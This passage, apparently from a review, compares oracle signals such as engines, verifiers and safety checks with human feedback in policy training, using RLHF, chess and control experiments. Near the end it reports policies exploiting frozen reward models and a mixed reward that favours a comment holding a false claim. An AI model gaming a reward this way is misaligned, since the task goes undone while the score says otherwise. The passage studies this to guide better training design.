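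How readily the policy should ask the oracle depends on the penalties for mistakes and questions. If the penalty is 100 for a mistake and 5 for a question, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a mistake is above 5% and the oracle can prevent it. This rule requires well-calibrated probabilities. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' classifier weighted missed blind spots and unnecessary questions equally, so a lower threshold would probably have earned more reward but led to more questions.

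A fast policy keeps most of its speed advantage over a slow oracle if it consults the oracle only occasionally. If the ChessBench student consulted its oracle on one position in ten, its average time per position would rise from 57 to about 210 milliseconds. But the slowest decisions would still take more than 1.5 seconds, which is too long for a machine that needs a command every few milliseconds.

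In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) avoid this delay by checking the network's output instead of running the predictive controller. Their network proposes a sequence of commands, and a quick simulation checks whether this plan keeps the machine within its limits and ends in a region where a simple controller can safely take over. If it doesn't, or if it scores worse than the fallback on the control objective, the machine follows the fallback, which is the rest of the previous plan with one command from the simple controller at the end. The fallback is always safe because the previous plan had already passed the check.

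In simulated flights of a quadcopter near a wall, the network alone stayed within the limits in 84.8% of runs. With the check, every run stayed within the limits, and the fallback supplied only 8.16% of commands. The network and the check together took 0.21 milliseconds, about four orders of magnitude less than solving the control problem.

In a chemical reactor, the controller used the fallback far more often, for 48.8% of commands, although the network alone was safe in 99.9% of runs. Almost all of the network's rejected plans were safe but scored worse than the fallback on the control objective. Frequent fallback use therefore does not necessarily indicate danger, so it helps to record the reason for each rejection.

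Unlike the Hoeffding certificate, this guarantee doesn't allow some fraction of starts to be unsafe, and it doesn't depend on how well the network imitates the controller. But it requires a safe plan at the start and an exact model of the machine. With a model error like the one in the impact wrench, a plan that passed the check could still be unsafe on the real machine.

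## Comparing and combining oracle signals with human feedback

Where no oracle covers a task, people have to supply the labels, corrections or preferences. A few experiments used both people and an oracle on the same task, so we can compare the two directly.

### People and a simulated judge on the same tasks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games without access to the true reward. A judge compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

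If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to two clips, it predicts that the judge will prefer the first with probability

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two ratings predicts the stronger player's score.

The judge was either a person or a program that knew the true reward and always picked the clip that earned more of it. In the robot tasks, people made 700 comparisons per task. Their labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. But with a four-legged robot called Ant, people did significantly better than the program. They had been told to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, which was a useful hint.

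Each Atari game used 5,500 human labels. In most games, human labels worked about as well as the program's simulated labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer simulated labels. In Q*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than simulated ones. An untrained policy rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from, but people also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

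These comparisons are rough, because each human result comes from a single run and each simulated one is an average of three or five.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) made a similar comparison on nine games, starting from an expert's demonstrations and using up to 6,800 labels per game. People did better than the simulated judge only in Beamrider. They did about equally well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration.

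People mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs. When the team added random mistakes at these rates to the simulated labels, results were not much worse in most games, but they were significantly worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

The people giving feedback also taught a different goal from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the score does not penalise, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

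Whether these labels were wrong depends on the goal. The experiments measured success by the game's score, which favours a judge that knows the score. Someone who wanted the character in Montezuma's Revenge to survive might have approved of the labels for that game. But the point of Pong is to win, so the Pong labels failed by any reasonable standard.

People may have an advantage over simulated teachers when they can see the effect of their feedback. In *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019), a teacher watches a policy and occasionally corrects it by increasing or decreasing its current action. The researchers simulated a teacher that compared each action with a reference policy's, and they made as many as 20% of its corrections wrong. These errors badly hurt an older learning method's performance at balancing a pole on a cart, but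 the method reached top performance with four human teachers. The researchers point out that people repeat a correction if it had too little effect, whereas the simulated teacher doesn't adapt. The people may also have made fewer mistakes.

### What simulated people leave out

Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers often test new methods on simulated people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, started with a perfect judge and added one human trait at a time:

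- noisy choices, which follow the formula above, so that close calls produce more mistakes
- short-sightedness, which gives less weight to the early part of a clip (a reward ten steps before the end counts only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%)
- skipped questions, when neither clip shows good behaviour
- ties, when the clips are about equally good
- accidental mistakes, which reverse 10% of the answers.

Two standard methods learned well from correct labels but often did poorly with noisy choices or accidental mistakes. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, a judge that skipped questions or declared ties was more useful than one that always picked the better clip. It therefore makes sense to let human labellers skip questions or declare ties too.

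*Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) and *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) use simpler simulations that vary only how often the teacher responds and how often its advice is good. Karalus and Lindner note that real people become frustrated when their feedback seems to have no effect, but their simulation does not model this frustration.

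Simulated judges can also miss the context of a clip. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled pairs of clips themselves and found that their choices often differed from those of a program that added up the rewards in each clip. In a maze, for example, the researchers could see which robot was heading in the right direction, information the program didn't have.

The team then trained policies on the human labels with two reward models. The standard model scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The team's model takes earlier steps into account and gives more weight to important moments. The table shows the policies' average scores on three groups of tasks, alongside results from training on the true reward.

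| Tasks | True reward | Human labels, standard model | Human labels, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

The labels evidently contained much more information than the standard model could use. Some of the apparent weakness of human feedback may therefore come from wrong assumptions about how people judge. Simulated labels also aren't always easier to learn from. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one method did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones.

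People's preferences also depend on what they think the policy can do. For example, someone who expects a robot to stumble may prefer a detour to a short path along a cliff. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studied such beliefs with simulated labellers in a grid world. When the policy's actions had little or no noise, labels that assumed a perfect policy gave the best results, so a mistaken belief doesn't always do harm.

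In some datasets, human preferences often contradict the official reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that this is true of 60% of human labels in one dataset for a simulated robot hand, and 55% in another. The paper treats these contradictions as noise, and its simulations show that learning suffers badly as the noise rate approaches 50%. But random guessing would contradict the reward only half the time, so unless the samples were small, the labellers were probably judging by something other than the reward.

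### Human mistakes depend on the question

Chess players are more likely to go wrong in some positions than in others, so reversing 10% of the answers at random is not a good model of their errors. Anderson and colleagues used their tablebase to check 24.6 million endgame moves by online amateurs and 880,000 by the world's strongest tournament players. For each position, they calculated the *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that would worsen the result. If 18 of 20 legal moves throw away a win, the blunder potential is 0.9.

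A simple formula roughly fits the results. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given good move as any given bad one, and β is the blunder potential, the probability of a mistake is

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players, which gives these error rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
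| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The position often affected the error rate more than the player's skill did. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 erred more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict mistakes in a sample where half of the moves were mistakes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes with 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left. Adding ratings and time to the difficulty measures did not improve accuracy.

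A position's difficulty depends on more than its blunder potential. Among positions with the same numbers of good and bad moves, the opponent's possible replies still predicted mistakes with about 70% accuracy. In a few common positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones.

These error rates come from amateurs playing three-minute games, not labelling data, so they won't carry over to other tasks. But if labellers' mistakes also cluster on hard questions, a majority vote won't remove them. Suppose three people answer each yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If every question is equally hard and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of questions. Now suppose one question in six is so misleading that each person gets it wrong 60% of the time, and the others are so easy that nobody gets them wrong. Each person's average error rate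 is still 10%, but the majority is wrong on 65% of the misleading questions, or 10.8% of all questions, so voting makes the labels slightly worse.

Asking easier questions may therefore be more effective than hiring better labellers. If the formula also applied to pairs of moves, an amateur comparing one good move with one bad move would be wrong about 6% of the time, far less often than when choosing among 20 moves, 18 of them bad.

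It also helps to know which labels to recheck. Players who thought longer about a move were more likely to get it wrong, even in the same position, so a slow answer can indicate a mistake. People's intuition about difficulty is less reliable. Anderson and colleagues showed 720 volunteers pairs of positions and asked in which one White had made a mistake. The volunteers were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for a program that relied mainly on the difficulty of the position.

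### Verifiers and preferences in language models

Developers of language models can use verifiers for mathematics and code, but they need preferences for qualities such as clarity and tone. These preferences can come from people or be synthetic. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) trained a language model to judge other models' answers, once on synthetic preferences and once on human ones. The human labels brought smaller gains in each round and did not produce a better judge. Starting with human labels and continuing with synthetic ones brought no clear benefit either. But other researchers got slightly better results from the same human dataset by training a different type of judge, so the result reflects the training method as much as the labels.

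Synthetic preferences do not always agree with human ones. *PADMÉ* (2026) generates labelled pairs for testing the programs that evaluate language-model agents. On 150 pairs, the synthetic label matched the majority of three human annotators 73.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The match rate was 84.6% among the pairs that passed the method's filters. The annotators were almost as confident on these pairs as on the full set, so the filters did not simply keep the easy pairs.

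The rate at which verifiers and people agree doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. Where researchers checked, neither was reliable enough to trust by default. The audited mathematics verifier rejected many correct answers, and most of the rechecked database queries written by people needed fixing. Because these were different tasks, the results don't show whether people or verifiers are more accurate in general.

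### Are oracles better where they exist?

Oracles can produce far more labels than people can. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At 4 seconds each, labeling the 15.3 billion action-values in the ChessBench dataset would take one person about 1,900 years.

Human labels can be cheap for small datasets. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours of work and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation. But these were snap judgements by people without special training, whereas a strong chess player might need several minutes to assess a written analysis.

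Oracles are also more consistent than people. Two contractors may label similar clips differently, and because contractors work at an uneven pace, too many of their labels may come from one stage of training.

The main argument against relying on an oracle is that people chose what it measures. The designers of the robot tasks had included a penalty for large forces in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed it because people watching a video can't see these forces, so the penalty matched their preferences poorly. Someone also decided that dying in Montezuma's Revenge would not lower the score. An oracle applies such choices consistently, whether or not they are right. The rules of chess define a win, so there is little to dispute, but a chess tutor's aim is much less clear.

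People can also teach behaviour for which nobody has written a reward. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and *Preference Transformer* later taught it double backflips with 300.

Human feedback is especially useful where no oracle exists. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) corrected image classifiers that relied on irrelevant features. One such classifier identified blond hair partly by the brightness of the whole picture. A program altered each image until the classifier changed its answer, and a teacher judged whether the alteration had affected the right feature. In this experiment, a human teacher and an oracle network with only 91% accuracy gave similar results. For another classifier, which sorted ovarian follicles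 in tissue images, the team had no oracle and a person did all the checking.

One weakness of preferences is that they record which option is better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues note that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. An engine's action-values show the size of that difference.

A reward model trained on preferences also becomes a fixed oracle once its training stops, and a policy can exploit its errors. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models that had worked well and used them to train new policies. In three games, the new policies did much worse than those trained while the reward model was still learning. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected all the labels at the start. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which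 led to extremely long rallies. In both experiments, the reward model needed fresh labels on the policy's current behavior. Human error wasn't the cause, because the labels came from a simulated judge that knew the true reward.

### Dividing the work

An oracle should check the claims it can judge reliably, while people set the aim, handle unclear cases and audit the oracle. In practice, this could work as follows:

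1. People write down what the policy is for and what a good answer contains.
2. They separate the claims that an oracle can check from qualities such as clarity or relevance.
3. Before training and at intervals during it, they audit the oracle on the policy's own answers.
4. During training, the oracle checks every claim within its range. People compare answers on the remaining qualities and may skip a question or declare a tie.
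5. People review cases outside the oracle's range, cases where its answer changes with more computation, and answers that the oracle accepts but people dislike.
6. When people and the oracle disagree, someone looks for independent evidence and records who was right. If one of them is usually wrong about a certain kind of question, the other takes it over.

In step 6, a person's confidence isn't independent evidence. In a chess position where most moves are mistakes, the engine's evaluation is much more likely to be right than a human reviewer's, but it doesn't show whether a comment suits a beginner.

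A small set of human labels can also help correct a larger set of synthetic ones. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained image generators on preference pairs. In some experiments, humans labeled 25% of the pairs and a model labeled the rest. The method uses the human labels to limit the effect of errors in the synthetic ones. It scored higher than standard preference training in every comparison, though some differences were small. The largest gains came when the synthetic labels were systematically biased, for example towards animated images over photorealistic ones. The method also scored higher with as few as 100 human labels among 5,000 pairs.

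When one reward combines both signals, a high score from human feedback can outweigh a false claim. Suppose a chess comment's reward is the average of the share of its claims that the engine confirms and a helpfulness score from 0 to 1 based on human preferences. A comment with three true claims and a helpfulness score of 0.5 earns (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A comment with two true claims, one false claim and a helpfulness score of 0.9 earns (0.67 + 0.9)/2 = 0.78, so training favours the comment with the false claim.

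To avoid this, the designer could give no reward to a comment with any false claim. The oracle's false negatives then matter more. If the engine wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, about 6% of comments with three true claims get no reward. The policy could also avoid the risk by making no checkable claims, so the designer should require some.

### A small labelling budget

Suppose a team is training a chess tutor that comments on games by players rated around 1200. The tutor has written 10,000 comments, each with three claims that an engine can check. At one second per claim, the engine needs a little over 8 hours. A strong player who took two minutes per claim would need 1,000 hours. The team can afford 40 hours of that player's time, or 1,200 judgements, and might divide them like this:

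| Task for people | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Compare two comments for usefulness to a 1200-rated player | 500 |
| Give a second opinion on some of these comparisons | 100 |
| Audit the engine's verdicts before training | 200 |
| Review unclear cases | 200 |
| Repeat the audit during training | 200 |

The second opinions should come from a different person. If the two disagree on many pairs, the instructions may be unclear or the comments may suit different tastes. The team should find out why before training on the labels.

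Five hundred comparisons are enough to detect a moderate improvement. If people prefer the new version of the tutor in 55% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50.6% to 59.4%. A smaller preference could easily be due to chance.

The audit should concentrate on claims where errors are likely. Suppose 27,000 of the 30,000 claims are about tactics, and the team expects 1% of the verdicts on them to be wrong. The other 3,000 are about long-term plans, with an expected error rate of 20%. A purely random sample of 200 would include only about 20 claims about plans. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, the team should sample each group in proportion to

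N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of claims in the group and p is the expected error rate. This gives 138 claims about tactics and 62 about plans. The standard error for plans falls from about 9 percentage points to 5, while the estimate for tactics becomes only slightly less precise.

If the audit finds that 15 of the 62 verdicts on plans are wrong, the estimated error rate is 24%. Having people check all 3,000 claims about plans would take 100 hours, two and a half times the whole budget. The team could instead remove these claims from the engine's reward, keep the engine's checks on tactics, and use some of the 200 judgements set aside for unclear cases to see whether the tutor's advice about plans is getting worse.
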